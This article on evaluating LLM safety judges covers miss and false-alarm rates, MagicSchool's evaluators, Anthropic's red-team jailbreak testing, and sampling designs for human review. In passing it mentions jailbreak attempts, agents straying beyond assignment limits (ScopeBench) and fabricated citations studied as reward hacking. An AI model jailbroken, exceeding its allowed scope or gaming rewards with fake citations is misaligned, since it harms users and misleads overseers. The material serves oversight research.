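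The post doesn't explain how Anthropic established that those queries were harmless, but this matters little when nearly all traffic is harmless. Since false alarms are only some of a system's flags, its false-alarm rate can't exceed:

r / (1 − π)

Here r is the share of all queries that the system flags, and π is the share that are truly harmful. If the system refuses 0.05% of all traffic and 1 query in 1,000 is harmful, the false-alarm rate is at most about 0.05%, even if every refusal was a mistake. Misses are harder to bound because a harmful conversation that gets through looks like the rest of the traffic.

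Anthropic paid for attacks on its system to look for misses. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours on 198,000 attempts and found one high-risk vulnerability, which Anthropic reports as 0.005 per thousand queries. They found no universal jailbreak, a single method that works on many requests. This is good evidence that the system is hard to break, but calculating a miss rate would require the number of attempts that drew harmful content from Claude, including content that didn't amount to a high-risk vulnerability. The result also depends on the testers' skill.

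### MagicSchool's 21 evaluators

MagicSchool, a company whose AI tools serve millions of teachers and students, has published results for each judge it uses. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (2026) describes 21 LLM judges, which the company calls evaluators. Each checks for one kind of failure, such as danger to students, flattery or a reply that stops halfway. Staff use them to help decide what to fix in the products, while separate systems moderate live conversations.

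Analysts were giving most of their attention to false alarms. On a benchmark of 2,482 synthetic cases, the original judges raised 4,002 flags across 84% of the cases, and only 24 of the flags (0.6%) were correct.

MagicSchool made three changes to its judging. It ran most judges several times on each case and flagged a case only if every run found a failure. For each evaluator, it chose among Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4. It also softened the criteria, often by requiring a failure to be unambiguous or to dominate the response. For example, the old flattery criteria could flag any reply with three phrases of strong praise, even if the reply also gave a student specific, useful corrections. Under the new criteria, the number of phrases isn't enough by itself to flag a reply.

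Afterward, the judges raised 88 flags, of which 43 (49%) were correct. The counts in the table follow from the published rates.

| Evaluators | Flags before | Flags after |
|---|---|---|
| Shallow content | 1,358 | 3 |
| Writing artifact | 1,085 | 1 |
| Student safety | 35 | 6 |
| Six output-quality evaluators | 527 | 65 |
| The other 12 | 997 | 13 |
| All 21 | 4,002 | 88 |

Two evaluators of educational value produced 61% of the original flags, so much of the improvement came from fixing them. About three-quarters of the remaining flags concern quality problems, such as incomplete replies or faulty math. The overall precision of 49% is therefore weak evidence about the student-safety judge, which raised only six flags.

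The number of correct flags rose from 24 to 43, which is surprising for a stricter system. Either the original judges missed at least 19 real failures while flagging most of the benchmark, or the two audits applied different standards, or both. MagicSchool strengthened nine of the judges against particular failures. The first audit also used fixed rules to reject many flags, while people checked every flag in the second.

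To check that the changes hadn't hidden serious problems, MagicSchool tested the judges on 570 synthetic cases, each written to contain an unmistakable failure. Staff wrote the most sensitive ones, about self-harm and abuse, with the help of an open model because commercial models refused to produce realistic examples. The final judges caught every case. Eight of the original judges had missed some, and the one that checks math had caught only 73%.

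A judge that scores perfectly on a small set may still miss some cases. The student-safety judge caught all 79 of its cases but could still miss up to about 5% of similar ones. The judge with the smallest set, 12 cases, could miss up to about 26%.

The larger uncertainty concerns milder failures, which the test didn't include. Requiring unanimity removes the cases that a judge flags inconsistently. Suppose a judge flags an egregious failure in 99% of runs and a moderate one in 60%. Three independent runs would all flag the egregious failure 97% of the time, but the moderate one only 22%. Repeated runs of one model tend to agree, so the real loss is probably smaller, but a test of egregious failures wouldn't measure it.

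MagicSchool sends cases with split verdicts to a secondary channel, which could recover some of the missed failures. However, the runs stop once one finds no failure. In the example, the first run would pass 40% of the moderate failures, and these would never get a second verdict that could disagree with the first.

Softer criteria can also hide milder failures by changing what counts as a failure. A reply that flatters a student in one paragraph and gives good advice in the next might have failed under the old criteria but pass under the new ones. Some of these changes correct mistakes in the old standard and others may lower the standard, but the precision figure can't distinguish between them. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* acknowledges that it didn't measure the judges' sensitivity to moderate or borderline failures. One way to measure it would be to test the judges on a synthetic set of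 moderate cases.

Precision may also be lower in everyday use. MagicSchool adjusted the judges on the same benchmark it used to report results, and it wrote the benchmark's cases because real failures are too rare to measure directly. If failures were a tenth as common in real conversations as in the benchmark and the judges' error rates stayed the same, precision would be about 9%.

MagicSchool accepts the risk of more misses because these judges only guide product decisions, and considers the unanimous rule unsuitable for front-line moderation. It also abandoned five broader evaluators that checked whether a response followed all of its instructions, because they still flagged between 2% and 21% of the benchmark after the changes. Liao and colleagues found the opposite tendency, with judges becoming more lenient as the list of rules grew. Both results support giving each important rule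 its own judge, and they don't conflict, since MagicSchool never compared verdicts on the same rule alone and in a list.

### What outsiders can check

MagicSchool keeps its full criteria secret, and AI developers also keep much of what they do secret. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, a study by outside researchers who had no access to frontier companies' monitoring systems, calls for more testing of those systems. Kaiyom and colleagues made a similar complaint about external evaluations in 2024, noting that the UK's institute had published results for five models without naming them and that other researchers couldn't corroborate the tests outside groups ran for Anthropic and OpenAI before releases.

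Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it is commercially sensitive or useful to attackers. The company has therefore begun giving a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. Depending on what this access includes, the team could label a random sample of flagged and unflagged conversations and directly measure how often harmful ones go unflagged.

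An earlier METR review had much narrower access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto or redact it, but made no redactions, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions. A review based only on a company's report can find gaps in the company's reasoning, but not labeling errors that the report doesn't mention.

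Published advice on reporting evaluation results is becoming more specific. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's innovation ministry (ISED) asks evaluators to give readers enough information to understand, trust and responsibly use the results. The document is part of a series by an international network of government AI evaluators. For comparisons under a shared setup, OpenAI recommends disclosing the tasks, tools, scoring method, budget and known limitations.

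An evaluator that lists only the judge and its prompt under "scoring method" doesn't give readers enough information to interpret a difference between two models. Readers also need the judge's miss and false-alarm rates for each model, and a description of how people chose the outputs they reviewed. MLCommons disclosed that its jailbreak judge has a high false-alarm rate, which gives readers a reason to be careful with the grades.

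## Studies of how to spend a limited amount of human review

An evaluator with 1,000 outputs and enough money for 200 human labels has to decide which outputs people will read. The best choice depends on what the labels are for. Having people read the outputs that the judge most likely got wrong will correct the most labels. Estimating the rate of harmful outputs requires a sample that also represents the outputs nobody will read, so the evaluator has to select outputs at least partly at random.

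Only the outputs that two judges label differently can show which judge is more accurate, because when they give the same label, both are right or both are wrong. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) relied on this when it compared a judge called JEV with GPT-6. On two tasks, using human labels for the disputed items instead of the benchmarks' own labels shifted the comparison toward GPT-6 by 1.7 and 3.3 percentage points. But reviewing only disputed outputs can give the wrong harmful rate. In the earlier example of two judges that disagreed on 48 of 1,000 outputs, reviewing only those 48 put the rate at 6.2% instead of 5%.

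### Choosing which labels to correct

Starting with the outputs most likely to be wrong seems like the obvious way to correct labels. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, argue that this can waste time, because some errors are much easier to fix than others. They rank answers by:

review value = risk × ease of correction × severity / cost of review

The test used 720 answers to questions about financial reports and scientific claims, half of them with planted errors. With a limit of 144 reviews, ranking by risk alone selected about 142 wrong answers, and ranking by review value selected 144. But a fixed rule could correct about 102 of the errors selected by review value and only 43 of those selected by risk alone.

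In one run, the review-value ranking selected 56 of the 60 wrong numbers but none of the 60 answers that overstated the scope of a finding. Overall, it left more severe errors unreviewed than the risk ranking did. Park and colleagues assigned the values for ease and severity themselves, so the test doesn't show how quickly real reviewers would fix these errors. In safety labeling, a reviewer can usually correct a wrong label just by reading the output, so severity and reading time would probably matter more.

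The judge's scores also have to suit the way the team uses them. Apollo Research (2026), an AI safety organization, points out that a team looking for the 50 worst records of an agent's actions only needs a judge that ranks them correctly. If every score above 8 triggers a review, the scores themselves have to be accurate. A judge that scores everything two points too low would still find the worst 50, but it would trigger too few reviews.

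### Estimating a rate with 200 labels

In the running example, 50 of the 1,000 outputs are harmful, and the judge flags 40 of them along with 38 safe outputs. If people label a simple random sample of 200, the standard error, which is the typical distance between the estimate and the true rate, is:

√[(1 − 200/1,000) × 0.05 × 0.95 / 200] ≈ 0.014

That is about 1.4 percentage points. The first factor makes the error smaller because people have read a fifth of the set.

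Now suppose people review all 78 flagged outputs and a random 122 of the 922 unflagged ones. They learn exactly how many flagged outputs are harmful, so the only sampling error comes from the unflagged group, where 10 of 922 outputs (1.08%) are harmful:

(922/1,000) × √[(1 − 122/922) × 0.0108 × 0.9892 / 122] ≈ 0.008

The standard error falls to about 0.8 points. A simple random sample would need about 420 labels to match it.

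The best split follows a rule that the statistician Jerzy Neyman published in 1934. Neyman allocation gives each group a share of the labels proportional to:

number of outputs in the group × √[p × (1 − p)]

Here p is the harmful share of the group. The square root is largest when half of the outputs are harmful and smallest when nearly all have the same label, in which case a few labels are enough to describe the group. The square root is 0.50 for the flagged outputs and 0.104 for the unflagged ones. Multiplying by the group sizes gives 39 and 95.5, so the flagged group should get 29% of the labels.

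| How people choose the 200 outputs | Flagged | Unflagged | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | about 16 | about 184 | 1.38 points |
| Random sample from each group, in proportion to its size | 16 | 184 | 1.08 points |
| All flagged outputs, then random unflagged ones | 78 | 122 | 0.81 points |
| Neyman allocation | 58 | 142 | 0.78 points |

Neyman allocation is only slightly better here than reviewing every flag. Most evaluators would reasonably choose to review every flag, since that also removes all 38 false alarms from the final labels.

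The estimate has a standard error of 0.8 points, but it moves in jumps, rising by about 0.76 points for each miss that reviewers find among the 122 unflagged outputs. Those outputs would contain 1.3 misses on average, and there is a 24% chance that reviewers find none. The estimate would then be 4.0%, and the usual formula would give a standard error of zero, even though the full set could plausibly contain as many as 25 misses, which would make the true rate 6.5%.

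*ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents stay within the limits of an assignment, used a stratified sample to check its judge. An expert labeled 50 flagged and 50 unflagged runs without seeing the judge's verdicts, and found 36 violations among the flagged runs and none among the unflagged ones. Unweighted, these labels would give the judge a specificity of 78%. Weighting raised the figure to 90.5%, because flagged runs made up half of the sample but a smaller share of the full set.

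The reported sensitivity of 100% is less certain. Finding no violations in 50 unflagged runs is compatible with a violation rate of up to about 7% among all unflagged runs. The published figures imply that the judge flagged about 27% of the runs, so its true sensitivity could be as low as 79%.

Weighting can correct for how people chose the sample, but not for the judge's influence on the human labels. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026), a person agreed with an LLM judge on 110 of 120 sampled explanations, or 92%. All ten disagreements involved a verdict that was common in the sample but rare in the full set, so weighting raised agreement to 98.6%. However, the person had seen the judge's verdicts, so the paper treats its kappa as an upper bound.

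### When most of the errors are misses

Reviewing every flag is a poor use of labels when the judge misses most of the harm. Model B, from the earlier comparison of two models, produced 100 harmful outputs, and the judge flagged 40 of them along with 36 safe ones. Reviewing all 76 flagged outputs and 124 unflagged ones gives a standard error of 1.9 points, no better than a simple random sample of 200. Neyman allocation would assign 29 labels to flagged outputs and 171 to unflagged ones, lowering the standard error to 1.7 points.

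Farahat's study of job postings, though not about safety, shows how many misses a review of flagged items alone can overlook. Judged by the text of the postings, about 95% of the language model's "remote" labels were right, so reviewers who checked only those postings would have approved the model. But the model missed 55% of the jobs that employers had marked as remote.

After adjusting for job type, Farahat found that remote jobs paid about 16.2% more than others using the employers' labels, but only 9.0% more using the model's. Removing the model's false alarms lowered the latter figure to 8.0%, while removing its misses raised it to 16.5%. Farahat also split the postings into ten groups by how likely the model was to flag jobs of that type. Misses accounted for 75% to 99% of the bias in every group, so further review needed to focus on the postings the model had not flagged.

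Farahat shows that false alarms usually distort this kind of comparison more than misses do when a judge's errors are random and the category is rare. Misses mattered more in the job data because there were many of them and the missed jobs paid more. For a simple rate, only the numbers of errors matter, so the 38 false alarms in the running example outweigh the 10 misses. Farahat recommends reviewing a small pilot sample of both flagged and unflagged records before deciding where to use the remaining labels.

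A pilot can also show which items a model misses most often. The model missed 45% of remote jobs in the shortest postings and 63% in the longest, since a long posting might mention remote work only once. If a safety judge had the same weakness, an evaluator could put long unflagged outputs in a separate group and sample more of them.

### Whether to spend labels on the judge

An evaluator can also use human labels to measure a judge's error rates and then apply the Rogan-Gladen correction to its verdicts. Choi and colleagues, whose tests on exam questions found that this saved human labels in only 6 of 56 model pairs, give a formula for the savings. In terms of harmful outputs, it is:

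label efficiency = π(1 − π) × J² / [π√(Se(1 − Se)) + (1 − π)√(Sp(1 − Sp))]²

An efficiency of 2 means that a simple random sample would need twice as many human labels as the judge's calibration set. The best pair tested was GPT-5.5 checking answers from the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B, with an efficiency of 1.45. The formula is optimistic because it assumes unlimited free verdicts and a calibration set with the ideal mix of correct and incorrect answers. Someone would have to screen extra answers to assemble that set.

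The judge in the running example has an efficiency of 0.65, so correcting its reported rate would take about 55% more human labels than a simple random sample. But using the same judge to divide the outputs into two groups cut the number of labels needed by more than half. An imperfect judge can therefore be much more useful for choosing which outputs people review than for measuring the rate.

Choi and colleagues show that the signal for grouping outputs doesn't have to be accurate either. They grouped GPT-5.5's exam answers by the model's stated confidence, drew random answers from each group and weighted the results. Models' stated confidence was often too high, but this didn't bias the estimates, because confidence was used only to group the answers.

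How the labels were divided among the groups mattered more. With 200 labels, the typical error in the estimated accuracy was 4.6 points when every group got the same number of labels and 2.5 points when labels were divided in proportion to group size. Neyman allocation, using the true accuracy of each group, lowered the error only slightly further, to 2.4 points. A simple random sample would have had an error of about 2.8 points, so dividing the labels equally was worse than not using groups.

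Prediction-powered inference can also combine human labels with a judge's verdicts. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), which presents the software package evalstats, advises against using a judge if the squared correlation between its labels and human labels is below 0.2. At 0.2, an estimate from 100 human labels would be only as precise as one from 125 without the judge, even if the judge labeled an unlimited number of outputs. The running example's judge has a squared correlation of 0.38, which would make an estimate from 100 human labels about as precise as one from 160. The paper also recommends labeling everything by hand if the set is small enough or if people don't agree well with one another.

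*Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) compared two ways of using several automated judges, which were to keep them all and adjust for their errors or to keep only the three or five most accurate. On four benchmarks, the first usually worked better when there were at least 30 human labels for calibration. The exceptions included cases with judges that were consistently worse than chance.

### Learning from confirmed examples only

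Some teams have labels of only one kind because people confirmed certain outputs and never reviewed the rest. Statisticians call this a positive-unlabeled problem. *Quantifying and Auditing LLM Evaluation via Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) studies it for judges that choose the better of two chatbot responses. People have confirmed some preferences, and the unchecked ones are a mixture of right and wrong.

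One method represents each response as a list of numbers and calculates the direction from the losing response to the winning one. It then matches a fixed share of the unchecked choices to the confirmed choices with the most similar directions. If an unchecked choice has only a weak match, the method reverses the judge's verdict.

Zhang and colleagues prove that, with enough confirmed examples, this method matches only correct choices, but the proof relies on strong assumptions. Real improvements must point in roughly the same direction, and the judge's mistakes must point clearly elsewhere. The share of choices to match also can't exceed the share that are correct, which is unknown. In their experiments, the corrected verdicts agreed with human preferences better than the original verdicts did and were less affected by features such as length.

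A safety team could use a similar method to search unflagged outputs for ones that resemble confirmed harm, and might well find some misses. But a new kind of harm might resemble none of the confirmed examples. The method also needs a limit on the same share that an evaluator would be trying to estimate, so it is better suited to correcting individual labels than to estimating rates.

### When few outputs have both kinds of label

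Evaluators often decide whether to trust a judge by comparing its verdicts with a small number of human labels. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) required in advance that its judge match at least 90% of hand-checked labels, and it matched 96%. The author then labeled another 150 citations, chosen to include more fabricated ones, without seeing the automated results. The judge caught 78% of the 73 fabricated citations, and 78% of the citations it flagged were fabricated.

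The published interval for the 78% figure, 67% to 86%, matches an unweighted calculation from 57 out of 73. The 78% therefore describes the enriched sample, and the judge might catch a different share of fabrications in the full set. The author supplied all the human labels.

On a small validation set, a bad judge can pass or a good one can fail by chance. The table shows how often three hypothetical judges would pass a 90% rule.

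| Judge | Passes with 50 labels | Passes with 200 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Right about 85% of outputs | 22% | 3% |
| Right about 93% of outputs | 86% | 96% |
| Flags nothing, when 5% of outputs are harmful | 96% | over 99% |

With 50 labels, the rule makes the wrong decision about the first judge 22% of the time and about the second 14% of the time. More labels fix both problems, but they make the useless third judge even more certain to pass. A rule based on sensitivity would reject it, but 50 random outputs would contain only two or three harmful ones with which to measure sensitivity.

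Dividing a small labeled set by category leaves even fewer examples for each estimate. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) validated a safety judge on 200 human-labeled responses and reports that most categories had too few examples for reliable estimates. If 200 labels were spread evenly over 20 categories, each would have ten. A judge that got all ten right could still misjudge about 31% of similar responses.

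Fewer labels may be enough to decide which of two systems is better. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) examined 23 pairs of systems in which people clearly preferred one system. It counted a sample size as sufficient if at least 95% of repeated samples pointed to the system that people preferred overall. Twenty-five human votes were enough for 15 of the pairs, 50 for another seven, and 100 for the last.

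Two of the five LLM judges needed only 25 verdicts to reach the human answer on 22 of the pairs. The other three failed to reach it on 6, 8 and 16 pairs at any sample size tested. Their verdicts favored the wrong system or were too evenly split, and more verdicts don't correct a judge that consistently prefers the wrong system. An evaluator would need some human votes to tell which kind of judge they had.

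### Escalation

Under an escalation rule, a judge labels the easy outputs and sends the rest to a stronger judge or a person. An output can be escalated because the judge's confidence is low or because judges disagree. Jaehun Jung, Faeze Brahman and Yejin Choi add a statistical guarantee to this rule in *Trust or Escalate* (2024). They use human labels to find a confidence cutoff above which a judge's verdicts agree with people at a chosen rate. Verdicts below the cutoff go to a stronger model, and if no model is confident enough, the system gives no verdict. On a set of chatbot comparisons where GPT-4 alone rarely reached 80% agreement with people, the method guaranteed 80% agreement while labeling almost 80% of the comparisons.

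This kind of guarantee doesn't make an estimate of a low rate reliable. Suppose a judge accepts 900 of the running example's 1,000 outputs with a guaranteed agreement of 95%. Up to 45 of those verdicts could be wrong without breaking the guarantee, which is almost as many as the 50 harmful outputs in the whole set.

Errors that a judge makes with high confidence never trigger escalation, and other judges tend to repeat them. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared 84 high-confidence mistakes by a specialized judge with three LLM judges' verdicts on the same items. The LLM judges made the same mistake in 218 of 252 verdicts, when about 121 would have been expected. One explanation in the paper is that the written criteria seem to point clearly to one answer, so every judge chooses it, even when the human label is different.

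The evaluator therefore has to check a random sample of the outputs that didn't trigger escalation. In the two-judge example, the judges disagree on 48 outputs, both flag 54 and neither flags 898. People could use the 200 labels on all 48 disputed outputs, all 54 that both judges flagged and a random 98 of the rest. They would find the 18 shared false alarms, and the standard error would be 0.7 points, compared with 0.8 for the best one-judge design. Without the random 98, they couldn't estimate how many harmful outputs both judges missed, which is six in this example.

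Reviewers can still focus on suspicious outputs, as long as every output has a known chance of being selected. If an output had a 10% chance of being selected, its label counts ten times. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) adapts the selection as human labels come in, and its confidence intervals remain valid no matter how often an evaluator checks them before deciding to stop.

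The paper tested the method with judges that were all biased in the same direction, judges whose errors were correlated at about 0.82, and judges that all failed on the same 8% of items. The intervals remained valid each time, and the method needed fewer human labels than the alternatives. Random selection makes the intervals valid, so a bad judge only increases the number of labels needed. The method can't correct mistakes in the human labels.

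### A protocol for 200 labels

An evaluator could combine these results as follows:

1. Write the criterion for harm, and decide whether the labels are for estimating a rate, comparing systems or correcting individual verdicts. The remaining steps assume that the main goal is a rate.
2. Finish adjusting the judge on other outputs, then fix its version, prompt and cutoff. The evalstats paper warns that even informal changes made after looking at disagreements can fit the judge to the human-labeled items and hide its errors.
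3. Run the judge on every output, and sort the outputs into flagged and unflagged groups. If there are two judges, put disputed outputs in a group of their own. Do the same for unflagged outputs of a kind that the judge is likely to miss, such as long stories.
4. Have people label a random pilot of about 30 outputs from each group. This is twice the minimum of 15 human labels that evalstats requires before it reports a corrected estimate.
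5. Use the pilot to divide the remaining labels by Neyman allocation. If the pilot finds no harm in a group, assume a small rate such as 1% or 2%, because a rate of zero would give the group no further labels. Draw the outputs at random.
6. Mix the groups together and hide the judge's verdicts. Have two people independently label at least a random part of the sample, and save their original labels before anyone settles a dispute.
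7. Multiply the harmful share of each group's sample by the group's share of all outputs, then add the results. If the sample from a group contains no harmful outputs, report an upper limit for that group.
8. Repeat the review for every model in a comparison, since the judge may miss much more from one than from another.
9. Use any leftover time to correct the verdicts that matter most, but don't add those hand-picked labels to the random sample.

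Readers can recompute a rate if the report gives three counts for each group. Suppose reviewers in the running example check every flagged output and find one miss among 122 unflagged outputs.

| Group | Outputs | Reviewed | Labeled harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 78 | 78 | 40 |
| Unflagged | 922 | 122 | 1 |

The estimated number of harmful outputs is 40 + 922 × (1/122) = 47.6, so the estimated rate is 4.8%.

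The report should explain how the evaluator drew each sample, whether it dropped any outputs, and how many tries each request had if one success was enough. It should include the criterion and the judge's version, prompt and cutoff, as well as how many people labeled each output, what they could see and how often they disagreed at first. If the evaluator also releases a file with each output's group, chance of selection, verdict and original human labels, readers can recalculate the rate under a different rule for settling disputes.
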